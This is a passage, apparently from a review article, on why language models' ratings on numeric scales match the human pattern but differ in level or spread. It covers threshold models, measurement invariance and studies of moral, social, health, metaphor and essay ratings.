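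Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, dispute how much this matters. In three large international datasets, they found that people in richer countries consistently rated their own social and economic status higher. If people judged themselves only against their neighbours, these ratings should be unrelated to how rich their country was. Kusano and Jami conclude that most people read a label such as "middle class" in an absolute way.

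Their finding rules out a complete reference-group effect, but not a partial one. If people everywhere moved their ratings four-fifths of the way towards the local norm, richer countries would still score higher and the correlation could still be strong, but the gaps between countries would be only a fifth of their true size. Heine and colleagues had not claimed a complete effect. The size of the effect probably also depends on the question. In *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?*, behaviour and other outside indicators of a country's conscientiousness correlated strongly with the country's reputation for it, but not with people's ratings of themselves.

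Heine and colleagues add that the effect distorts comparisons of averages between groups with different standards, but not comparisons within a group that shares a standard. A rater who is strict about what counts as a mop will presumably be strict about all five stories, so the strictness should not change the order of the stories, even if it changes the level of the ratings.

### The threshold model

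A standard statistical model makes this precise. It assumes that a rater first forms a judgement, which can have any strength, and then reports it as a whole number. On a scale from 1 to 7, six thresholds divide the weakest judgements from the strongest. A judgement below the lowest threshold becomes a 1, one between the lowest and the next becomes a 2, and so on. The model's formula is

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ)

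The left side is the probability that the rating is k or lower. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- μ (mu) is the average strength of the rater's judgement of this item.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of that judgement, or how much it varies from one occasion to the next. For a group of people, it also covers how much they differ from each other.
- τₖ (tau) is the threshold between a rating of k and a rating of k + 1.
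- Φ (phi) is the share of a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below a given value. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5.

The probability of the top rating is the probability mass above the highest threshold, 1 − Φ((τ₆ − μ)/σ). The table shows this probability for three hypothetical raters, all with σ = 1.

| Rater | Strength of judgement (μ) | Top threshold (τ₆) | Chance of a 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
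| Ana | 1.0 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Ben | 1.0 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Cleo | 0 | 0.5 | 31% |

Ana and Ben think the story is equally good, but Ben demands more before giving a 7. Cleo has the same standard as Ana but thinks less of the story. Ben and Cleo give a 7 equally often. If Ana represents the human participants and a language model gives a 7 in 31% of its answers, the model could be like Ben or like Cleo, and we can't tell which from its ratings alone.

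Nor do the rest of Ben's and Cleo's ratings, if all of Ben's thresholds are 1 higher than Cleo's. The formula depends only on the distance between the judgement and each threshold. If c is any number, then

((τₖ + c) − (μ + c))/σ = (τₖ − μ)/σ

so adding c to the judgement and to every threshold leaves every probability as it was. (Multiplying μ, σ and all the thresholds by the same positive number changes nothing either.) Statisticians call this an identification problem, which means that different values of the unknown quantities predict exactly the same data. Asking the model the same question ten thousand times would give a more precise figure than 31%, but Ben and Cleo would still fit it equally well.

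Ratings of more stories would not settle the matter as long as all the judgements, or all the thresholds, might have moved together. But if a rater keeps the same thresholds throughout, we can use the ratings to estimate how far apart that rater's judgements of different stories are, in units of σ.

Researchers get round the problem by fixing some values in advance. *High Acceptance of COVID-19 Tracing Technologies in Taiwan* sets the lowest threshold to zero and uses the same thresholds for all its questions, which makes the questions comparable. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*, which concerns how familiar items seem to one person, gives the judgements of one class of items a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a single rater, these choices are as harmless as measuring heights from sea level.

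With two raters, a similar choice is an assumption about the raters that could be false. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* describes a statistical model in which all raters have equal thresholds. A researcher who assumed this of people and a language model would attribute the whole gap in level between their ratings to a difference in judgement, but only because the assumption rules out a difference in thresholds.

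### How variability changes the mean

A gap between mean ratings can also arise because one rater's judgements vary more than another's. Suppose everyone's thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A rater with an average judgement of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 will have a mean rating of about 5.93. A group with a higher average judgement of 2.5, but a standard deviation of 3, will have a mean rating of only about 5.58. Because the scale stops at 7, the group's highest judgements raise its mean too little to offset its lowest ones.

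The psychologists Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke argue that treating ratings as ordinary numbers can even reverse the difference between two groups, as *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* reports. This problem seems particularly relevant to language models, because one model's repeated answers may vary far less than the answers of a group of people. The model and the group could then have the same average judgement but different mean ratings.

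A difference in thresholds also has less effect on mean ratings near the ends of the scale. With the same six thresholds and σ = 1, a story with an average judgement of 0 has a mean rating of 4.00, and one with an average judgement of 2 has a mean of 5.93. For a more generous rater whose thresholds are all 1 point lower, the means are 4.99 and 6.62, so the weaker story gains 0.99 points and the stronger one only 0.69. Uniformly lower thresholds can therefore narrow the spread of ratings as well as raise their level, and a narrower spread is not by itself evidence that a rater sees less difference between the stories.

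### Measurement invariance

Psychologists who want to compare groups have a formal version of the requirement that both use an instrument in the same way. It is called measurement invariance. An instrument has it if people with the same underlying trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test it with a questionnaire in which several items measure the same trait, and a simple model of each answer:

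answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how much the answer changes when the trait changes by one unit. The intercept is the average answer among people whose trait is zero. With short rating scales, researchers often replace the intercept with thresholds like those above.

Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each of which includes the one before:

- Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in both groups. If five items measure sociability in one group, they also do so in the other.
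- Metric invariance means that the loadings are equal too, so a one-unit change in the trait moves the answers by the same amount in both groups.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts or thresholds are also equal.

Metric invariance is roughly like the relationship between the Celsius and Kelvin scales. A rise of 10 degrees Celsius is a rise of 10 kelvins, so we can compare differences across the two scales. But we can't compare the readings directly, because water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and about 273 kelvins.

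Comparing averages requires scalar invariance because a group's average answer depends on its intercept. If the loadings are equal, the gap between two groups' average answers is the difference in intercepts plus the loading times the difference in their average trait levels. If one group's intercept is half a point higher, its average answer will be half a point higher even when the groups have the same average trait level.

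Political scientists often measure authoritarianism by asking which qualities a child should have, such as obedience or independence. Black Americans score higher than White Americans on these questions, although they express more egalitarian views on policy. In *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, Zheng (2026) found that the two groups had different thresholds on some items. Someone might, for instance, value respect for elders as a family norm without caring much for hierarchy in general. Allowing for the different thresholds shrank the gap but did not eliminate it. A failure of invariance therefore doesn't prove that a gap in level is entirely an artefact.

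Zheng could estimate the remaining gap only by assuming that at least one item worked in the same way for both groups. Without such an anchor item, a difference in the trait and a shift in the items are impossible to tell apart, as with Ben and Cleo. (A later section discusses anchor items as a remedy.)

### Human tests given to language models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers must show measurement invariance before they interpret a language model's score on a human test as they would a person's. They compare the usual practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead.

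Sühr and colleagues start from how psychologists build a test. Psychologists write items for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, collect answers from a sample of it, estimate the loadings and keep the items that work. This gives them a rule for turning that population's answers into scores. A language model does not belong to the population, so the loadings may not apply to it. The trait may not apply to it either, because psychologists defined the trait by how people differ from each other. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can check whether a model's answers have the structure the test assumes, and that the scores have no established meaning until they do. They do not claim to know that models lack a personality.

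They illustrate this with an item from the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire with 60 items. The item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in the answers (0.60 squared). When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%.

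This example is weaker than the argument it illustrates, because the human loading describes how 470 people differ from each other, while GPT-4's describes how one model's answers differ between runs of the same prompt. One person who took the test 100 times might not reproduce the human loadings either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so Sühr and colleagues had to leave those items out. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that invariance also failed in other set-ups, such as when the model answered as a series of characters.

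Language models also appear to agree, or disagree, with a questionnaire item regardless of its content. Many questionnaires include reversed items, such as "I am quiet" alongside "I am talkative", and a person who agrees with one tends to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of cultural values for language models, cites research in which the correlation between ordinary and reversed items ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people but from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of three models in which the tendency to agree reached 1.5 scale points, which would be enough to hide many of the differences between groups that psychologists study.

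More recent models do better on configural invariance, the weakest requirement. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models answered Big Five questions as simulated versions of particular people. Configural invariance held in many of the conditions, though in others it held only after one or more items were removed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. On the work engagement questionnaire, 27 of the models grouped the items more like people than a random shuffling of the items might, but the other 10 did not. Configural invariance establishes only that the items belong together, and comparing averages requires much more.

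Similar averages would not settle the question either. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the Big Five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that answered 4 to every item would average exactly 3 if half the items were reversed, because researchers subtract the answer to a reversed item from 6, which turns each 4 into a 2. The model would look like a typical person without having responded to the content of any item. Sühr and colleagues therefore consider matching averages too easy a test.

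No one appears to have published a direct reply to Sühr and colleagues. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2025) recommends borrowing methods from human testing, such as estimating the properties of each question and choosing questions to suit each model. Sühr and colleagues also want to borrow methods from psychology, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

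Sühr and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's defence of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models. Hardt argues that benchmarks drive progress because they rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch, the accuracy scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this as a case for rankings, but they deny that it makes the scores themselves meaningful or that it extends to comparisons between models and people.

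A more serious objection is that full invariance may be too strict a requirement. *GYROval* notes that cross-cultural researchers dispute the requirement, and that human questionnaires often fail the scalar test between countries. Critics would rather check whether scores relate to other facts as theory predicts, much as Kusano and Jami did with national wealth. This seems reasonable where such facts exist. But the failures between countries hardly make a model's level easier to interpret, because if even two groups of people use a questionnaire differently, there may be no single human level for the model to match.

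Part of the argument does not apply to experiments like Musker and Pavlick's. Their participants rated stories about mops and whistles, not themselves, so it does not matter whether GPT-4 has a personality. The problem of intercepts and thresholds remains, because GPT-4 and a person could attach different numbers to equally good stories.

### When a level does carry meaning

Ratings are easier to compare when the scale points describe something both raters can check. Heine and colleagues suggest that an answer such as "At least twice a day" is safer than "Strongly Agree", because it refers to a fact rather than a local standard. A researcher could similarly define a 3 for a chatbot's answer as "contains one factual error" and a 2 as "contains two or three". If a model then gives a 3 where people give a 2, they have counted the errors differently, and someone can check the answer to see which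 count is right. The raters may still disagree about what counts as an error, so these descriptions reduce differences in scale use but don't eliminate them.

A real zero or midpoint helps too. On a scale from −3 (very harmful) to +3 (very beneficial), 0 means that the harms and benefits balance. If people give a policy −1 and a model gives it +1, they seem to disagree about whether it does more harm than good. That matters more than the difference between 5 and 7 on a scale of how beneficial it is. But the middle of a scale is not always a real midpoint. The middle option in the Big Five questionnaire, 3, reads "Neutral; no opinion", and Sühr and colleagues also used it to record GPT-4's refusals to answer. A 3 in their data could therefore mean a balanced view, no view or no answer.

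Probabilities have a fixed meaning because they can be compared with what happens. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should occur. This agreement between probabilities and outcomes is often called calibration, but it is different from scale calibration, which concerns whether two raters use the same number for the same strength of judgement. Musker and Pavlick's causal question, how likely it was that John wiped up the spill, could have asked for a percentage. No outcome exists in a made-up story, but an answer of 90% where people say 70% would at least be a definite disagreement about John's chances. A 6 against a 5 is not. (Percentages are not immune to loose use either, since people sometimes say 50% when they have no idea.)

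Finally, the level of a rating matters when a decision depends on a cut-off, as in the earlier example of selecting faces. Suppose a company will release a new chatbot only if its answers get a mean safety rating of at least 6 out of 7 from an automated judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. The judge gives 6.2, but the company's human reviewers would have given 5.7. The company therefore releases a chatbot that its reviewers would have held back. The effect on users is the same whether the half-point difference came from a different judgement or a different use of the scale.

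The pass mark of a professional exam is also a cut-off, and examiners set it for people. Sühr and colleagues worry that reports of models passing the American bar exam encourage misplaced trust, and they mention three lawyers whom a US judge penalized for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The incident shows that users can expect a system to be able to check that a case exists, as they would expect of a person who had passed the exam, though it does not show that the exam results misled the lawyers.

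The company could give its judge's scores a meaning by comparing them with the harm that past releases caused. If versions that scored above 6.4 rarely caused serious harm and those below it often did, 6.4 would be a sensible cut-off, even if nobody knew what a human reviewer's 6.4 meant. The company would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the judge, the prompt or the scale, since any of these could change the cut-off.

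## How often do models match the human pattern but miss the level?

Researchers have compared model and human ratings of moral acts, words, metaphors, film scenes, personality profiles, health messages and student essays. In most comparisons that report both a correlation and the ratings themselves, the models follow the human pattern fairly well but differ from people in level or spread. Some models rate higher than people, some rate lower, and some rate higher at the top of the scale and lower at the bottom. Nobody can reliably estimate what percentage of comparisons show this mismatch, because many studies report only a correlation and the rest are not a random sample.

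### Moral judgements: more extreme at both ends

In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, Dillion and colleagues (2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios and people's average ratings. Even this model, now long obsolete, matched the human pattern closely, but the correlation does not show whether its ratings were as high as people's or as widely spread.

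Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University and colleagues looked at the ratings themselves, in a study for the journal *Scientific Reports*. As Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes it, they took 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations and compared the average ratings of 940 people with those of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5) and GPT-4o. The correlations were again high, but in 52 of the 60 situations the models' ratings clearly differed from people's. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. (As the five scenarios in the first section showed, two sets of ratings can correlate almost perfectly and still differ on every item.)

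The models also used few distinct ratings. Across the 60 situations, one used only nine and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 distinct values. Some of this difference arises because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere between two whole numbers, while a single answer usually can't. But the models also gave identical ratings to situations that people rated very differently, a failure to match the human pattern that the high correlations did not reveal.

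Two other studies of moral judgement used verdicts instead of ratings. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared how often models and people gave each verdict on a set of dilemmas. The closest models, from OpenAI, differed from people by 0.25 on average. For example, if 60% of people called an act acceptable, a model that far off would do so 85% or 35% of the time. The models were close to people where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were evenly divided, the gap for the OpenAI models grew to 0.34, and even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "Acceptable". This resembles Grizzard's finding that models rated neutral acts too favourably, although Grizzard measured ratings rather than shares of verdicts.

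Newer models are good at choosing the most common human verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of moral labels, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 88%. This comparison slightly favors the models, because a majority's label varies less than one person's. But labels don't record how wrong a rater thinks an act is, so two raters could agree on every label even if one consistently gave harsher ratings.

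### Judgements of people: the same widening

Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, found a similar stretch in ratings of people. Social attraction means how likeable someone seems and how easy they would be to get on with. The researchers wrote short profiles of six fictional employees, two meant to be attractive, two unattractive and two mixed. Each profile came in two versions that differed only in the person's name and pronouns, which had no significant effect on the ratings. The 198 human participants and 14 language models answered the same five questions about each profile on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages for the versions with swapped names and pronouns:

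| Profiles | People | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 5.57 | 6.23 | +0.66 |
| Mixed | 4.31 | 4.18 | −0.13 |
| Unattractive | 2.79 | 2.22 | −0.57 |

The gaps for the attractive and unattractive profiles were statistically significant, but the gap for the mixed profiles was not. In the original versions, the models' ratings were 0.49 points above people's for the attractive profiles and 0.49 points below for the unattractive ones.

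Across all the profiles in the table, people's ratings averaged 4.22 and the models' averaged 4.21. These means nearly match because the models' errors on the attractive and unattractive profiles cancel out, so comparing only the overall means would hide those errors. The gap between the attractive and unattractive profiles was 2.78 points for people and 4.01 for the models, which is over 40% larger.

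The correlation between human and model averages was 0.98 in both versions. A correlation that high was easier to get because there were only six profiles, which the researchers had designed to fall into three well-separated groups. People and models still disagreed about the order of two profiles. People preferred Theo, who is emotionally rather distant, to Priya, while the models preferred Priya.

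Mahmud and colleagues had earlier given 12 longer student profiles to 34 models, without a human comparison. The models ranked the profiles in nearly the same order, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.95 between pairs of models. But their mean ratings ranged from 3.87 for the strictest model to 5.09 for the most generous. That difference of 1.22 points is about twice the largest gap between people and models in the table. The standard deviation across profiles also varied by model, from 1.10 to 2.41. A study that uses one model could therefore find that it rates higher or lower than people do, depending on which model is used.

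Individual people's ratings of the attractive profiles also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.02 points, so the models' average was closer to the human mean than many participants' ratings were. The gap would still matter to a researcher who wanted to substitute model ratings for the human average, because collecting more model ratings would not remove it.

### Higher scores: health messages

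In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* (Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues, 2026), three commercial models mostly gave higher scores than human experts did. The experts had already scored a set of public health messages about infections and antibiotic resistance, which earlier language models had written. They rated each message from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on five criteria, such as persuasiveness and the reliability of the information. The three models then scored the same messages on the same criteria.

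The median total was 16 out of 25 for the experts, 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 19 for ChatGPT-5.2. Di Pumpo and colleagues also published how many times each rater gave each score, which is enough to calculate the means and standard deviations in this table.

| Rater | Mean score | Standard deviation | Scores of 1 or 2 | Scores of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.03 | 1.03 | 26% | 3% |
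| ChatGPT-5.2 | 3.62 | 0.91 | 12% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.63 | 0.68 | 3% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.74 | 0.92 | 11% | 22% |

The models averaged 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than the experts, and their scores were less spread out. Here, unlike in the moral and social ratings, the models avoided the bottom of the scale. The experts gave a 1 to 59 of their 505 scores, ChatGPT gave it seven times, and Claude and Gemini never did. (The standard deviations mix differences between messages with differences between criteria, so they are only a rough guide to how well each rater told the messages apart.)

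The upward shift that Di Pumpo and colleagues describe as consistent did not hold for every criterion. Claude and Gemini tended to rate the quality of the information lower than the experts did, but they rated persuasiveness much higher. ChatGPT did not differ significantly from the experts on either criterion. The gap was largest for how much a message would help against antibiotic resistance, which all three models rated far higher than the experts did.

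The results show a gap in level between the models' scores and the experts', but they include no correlation between the two, so they don't show a match in pattern. We can't assume one either, because LLaMA-3-8B's results in Tiwari's study showed that a model can rate generously without getting the order right. The experts are also an imperfect standard, since their agreement with each other was 0.62 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Di Pumpo and colleagues treat the experts' scores as a benchmark, not as the truth.

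### Lower scores: metaphors and Singapore English

Psychologists who study language need ratings of thousands of words and phrases, for example to choose equally familiar items for an experiment. Models could supply these ratings cheaply, so researchers in this field have compared model ratings with human ratings many times.

*Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) compares human ratings of 687 English and Italian metaphors with ratings from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which were given the same instructions as the human raters. The Spearman correlations between model and human ratings ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 for how easy a metaphor is to understand, from 0.37 to 0.65 for how easily it brings an image to mind, and from 0.20 to 0.65 for how familiar it is.

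The gap in level was mainly at the top of the scale. People gave high ratings to conventional metaphors, treating them as ordinary expressions, but the models rated them lower, so the error grew with the human rating. The slope of error against human rating was 0.37 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini. A slope of zero would mean that the error was the same size for all metaphors, but it could still be large, so GPT-4o-mini's low slope does not show that it was the most accurate of the three.

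A study of Singapore English gives a fuller record because it reports the means and standard deviations of both the human and the model ratings. Siew, Chang and Wong (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor*, used 283 words and phrases such as "shiok" (which people rated as very pleasant) and "suay" (unlucky). Between 62 and 90 students rated each of four qualities: valence (how pleasant a feeling the word evokes), arousal (how stirring it is), concreteness and humour. GPT-4o rated the same items from a prompt that said the words were Singapore English, and its figures are probability-weighted means.

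| Quality (scale) | Correlation | People: mean (SD) | GPT-4o: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (1–9) | 0.78 | 4.94 (1.04) | 5.30 (1.55) |
| Arousal (1–9) | 0.59 | 5.42 (0.68) | 4.36 (1.45) |
| Concreteness (1–5) | 0.69 | 2.83 (0.73) | 2.40 (1.09) |
| Humour (1–5) | 0.39 | 3.00 (0.42) | 2.93 (0.40) |

GPT-4o rated the words about a point less arousing than people did, and also less concrete, but slightly more pleasant. Its ratings of valence, arousal and concreteness were also much more spread out than people's, with more than twice the spread for arousal. By the formula from the first section, level accounts for a little under half of the mean squared difference in arousal ratings, and the rest comes from spread and pattern.

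Differences in procedure may explain part of the gap. The students first saw example words for the top, middle and bottom of each scale, while the valence prompt printed in Siew and colleagues' paper gave GPT-4o examples only for the two ends. A later section covers how such examples affect ratings. The prompt also strongly affected how well the model matched the human pattern. The correlation for valence fell from 0.78 to 0.42 when the prompt did not mention Singapore.

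### Where the levels matched

The humour ratings in the table match closely in mean and standard deviation but have the lowest correlation of the four, so the level matches much better than the pattern. By the same formula, pattern accounts for about 97% of the disagreement. GPT-4o's median was 3, the midpoint of the scale, and the human mean also happened to be 3.00. A statistical measure of the distribution of GPT-4o's ratings indicates that most were close to the centre, with a few far out. A rater with little idea which words are funny could match people's level on this scale by staying near the middle.

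*GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more convincing match. People and GPT-4.1 rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly 136 social features, such as crying or moral righteousness, were present in 468 images and 234 short film clips. Ten people rated each feature in each scene, and the researchers averaged five sets of ratings from the model. The correlation over all features was 0.79 for both images and clips. In the upper half of the scale, the model did not generally rate higher or lower than people, but below 5 it generally rated lower.

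Santavirta and colleagues suggest that people may be better at noticing faint signs of a feature. Averaging may also raise the human rating. If nine people rate the hostility in a scene 0 and the tenth rates it 5, the human average is 0.5. A model that answers 0 then counts as too low, although it agrees with nine of the ten people. Ratings can't go below 0 to balance the tenth person's answer. People also answered by moving a slider with no numbers on it, while the model had to write a number.

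Unlike most of the others, this study also measures how well one person predicts the average of the rest. For images, the typical correlation was 0.59 for a single person and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. The average of five people did about as well as the model for images, at 0.75, and better for film clips, at 0.81 against 0.74. GPT-4.1 therefore predicted the pattern of the average viewer's ratings better than one randomly chosen viewer would have. Because the comparison uses correlations, it doesn't show whether one person's level would have been closer than the model's.

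### Studies that measure agreement but not the gap

Essay scoring probably provides the most comparisons between models and human raters. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, most of which reported quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic equals the concordance coefficient from the first section when the standard deviations are computed by dividing by the number of essays. A value of 1 therefore means identical scores, and a gap in level lowers it.

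In their review, Li and colleagues recorded weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97 for some studies and correlations from 0.05 to 0.91 for others, with many of the correlations between 0.50 and 0.80. The correlations were slightly higher overall, as expected of a coefficient that ignores level, but this is weak evidence for a gap in level because the two sets of values come from different studies, with different essays and models. A low kappa could also mean that the model was too strict, too generous or simply bad at ordering the essays, and the review does not report the direction of the gaps.

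Agreement sometimes varied nearly as much within a single study as between studies. In one study, weighted kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. Agreement tended to be higher when the prompt included a detailed marking scheme and sample essays, though Li and colleagues caution that they did not test this systematically.

Research on emotion has a similar gap in its reporting. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had five models rate words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated. For words, GPT-4o's ratings of five basic emotions, such as happiness and disgust, had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with people's ratings. Correlations were weakest for arousal across the models and sets of items, as low as 0.59 in one case. But the study compares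 average ratings only through correlations, so its results don't show whether GPT-4o rated the pictures as more or less arousing than people did.

They do report a difference in spread, but of a different kind from the one in the earlier examples. They ran each model 20 times, as if it were 20 participants, and the standard deviation of the 20 ratings of each item was reliably smaller than the standard deviation among people, so a model's runs agreed with each other more than people did. A model can give each word the same rating every time and still rate different words very differently. In Siew and colleagues' data, for example, GPT-4o spread its ratings of different words more widely than people did.

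### Synthetic survey samples

Some companies and researchers have a model answer an opinion survey in place of a sample of people. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested this with "digital twins", model respondents that each represent a person with a particular profile. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Most survey results are percentages rather than ratings, but a percentage can be too high or too low, just as a mean rating can.

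In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. These two errors can occur together. In an invented example, 65% of one party's voters and 40% of another's support a policy, but the synthetic figures are 95% and 10%. The synthetic respondents then exaggerate the difference between the parties and almost eliminate the disagreement within each one. The overall result could still be close to the truth if the errors for the two parties offset each other, as they did for Mahmud's attractive and unattractive profiles.

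### What the comparisons have in common

In the comparisons that show where the gaps fall, no model rated everything higher or lower by the same amount. The gap depended on how good or bad the item was (moral acts, employee profiles), how high people rated it (metaphors, film scenes) or which question the researchers asked (Singapore English, health messages). This counts against the simplest version of Musker and Pavlick's explanation, that the model makes the same judgements as people but reports them on a shifted scale. Unevenly placed thresholds could still produce many of these gaps, and the next section discusses that and other causes.

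Widely varied items, such as Grizzard's situations and Mahmud's profiles, also make a high correlation easier to get, as the first section explained. In Mangiaterra and colleagues' data, the models' comprehensibility ratings for plainly literal and plainly nonsensical English sentences had correlations above 0.96 with people's ratings. For metaphors, where the differences are subtler, the same models' correlations on the same question were only 0.69 to 0.79.

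Finally, nearly all the human figures are averages over several people, often dozens or hundreds, while the model figures often come from one answer or a few similar ones. As the previous section explained, disagreement among people keeps their average away from the ends of the scale. A model could therefore be more extreme than the human average, as in the moral and social ratings, without being more extreme than a typical person.

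### What newer models have changed

Newer models generally match the human pattern better than older ones. For the familiarity of Italian metaphors, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.20 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.65 for GPT-4o, and Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually scored essays better than GPT-3.5. But GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-3.5-turbo on the familiarity of English metaphors. Still, the weakest correlations from 2023 are a poor guide to what current models can do.

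There is less evidence on level, and it is less encouraging. In Grizzard's study, GPT-4o's ratings were still clearly more extreme than people's, as text-davinci-003's had been. The three models that scored the health messages, released between November 2025 and February 2026, all gave higher scores overall than the experts did. However, the tendency to underrate familiar metaphors seems to have weakened after GPT-3.5-turbo. Newer models have since come out, so the reported gap sizes may already be out of date. To find out whether model ratings are converging on human levels, researchers would have to give each new model the same items and instructions and report the signed gap for each part of the scale, alongside the correlation.

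## Why do models use rating scales differently from people?

A model's ratings can be higher or lower than people's for reasons that have little to do with the items. The model might favour certain numbers, rate generously, lean towards one end of the scale whatever the question, or answer from a different point of view than the people did. It might also assess the items differently. Several of these causes can affect the same rating, and most of them would appear in the threshold model as a shift in the thresholds. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time, such as the answer format or the direction of the question, and see which ratings change.

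### Favourite numbers

A language model gives a rating by predicting a token such as "7", so how often a number appears in the training text may affect how often the model gives it as a rating. In Dolma, a large public collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about a million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". A model trained on such text might answer 25 even where 24 would fit better.

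Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that models' ratings pile up on a few numbers, a pattern known as heaping. They had five open models from 2024 rate political texts from 1 to 9. The texts were 935 campaign advertisements, rated for negativity, 334 survey answers, rated for fear of immigration, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, rated for grandstanding. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. The piles fell in different places for different models, so they can't all reflect the texts. (GPT-3's habit of answering 3, 4 or 5 whatever the story may have been heaping too.)

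To see what happens without numbers, Licht and colleagues showed the models two texts at a time and asked, for example, which advertisement was more negative. They turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for ranking things from paired contests:

P(text i beats text j) = e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ)

Here z is a text's position on the underlying scale. The researchers got reference scores from human annotators who had made the same kind of choices.

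Pairwise choices produced better scores than the numbers the models wrote when asked for a rating directly. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers used the probability-weighted mean from the first section instead of the single most probable number. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B's weighted ratings of the advertisements had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the human reference, compared with 0.87 for its pairwise scores. Much of the error in the direct ratings therefore came from reducing a range of probabilities to one number.

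Weighting can't help a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer, as Llama-3.3-70B did. Without examples in the prompt, its weighted ratings ordered the advertisements better than its pairwise choices did (a correlation of 0.89 against 0.83), but their typical error was larger (0.29 against 0.19 on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1). The clustering of ratings on a few answers hardly changed the order of the advertisements but distorted the distances between them.

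A researcher who switches to pairwise choices avoids the models' habits in using numbers but loses the level of the ratings, because adding the same amount to every z leaves every probability in the formula unchanged.

Heaping is not always a mistake. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions about social media comments, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. For the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, the estimated thresholds between the five answers were out of order, which in their statistical model means that some of the middle answers were never the most likely, however hateful the comment. But people had trouble with the genocide question too, and the data set's creators had merged its five answers into two. Most comments either call for genocide or don't, so a rater may have little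 use for the middle of that scale.

### Leniency and severity

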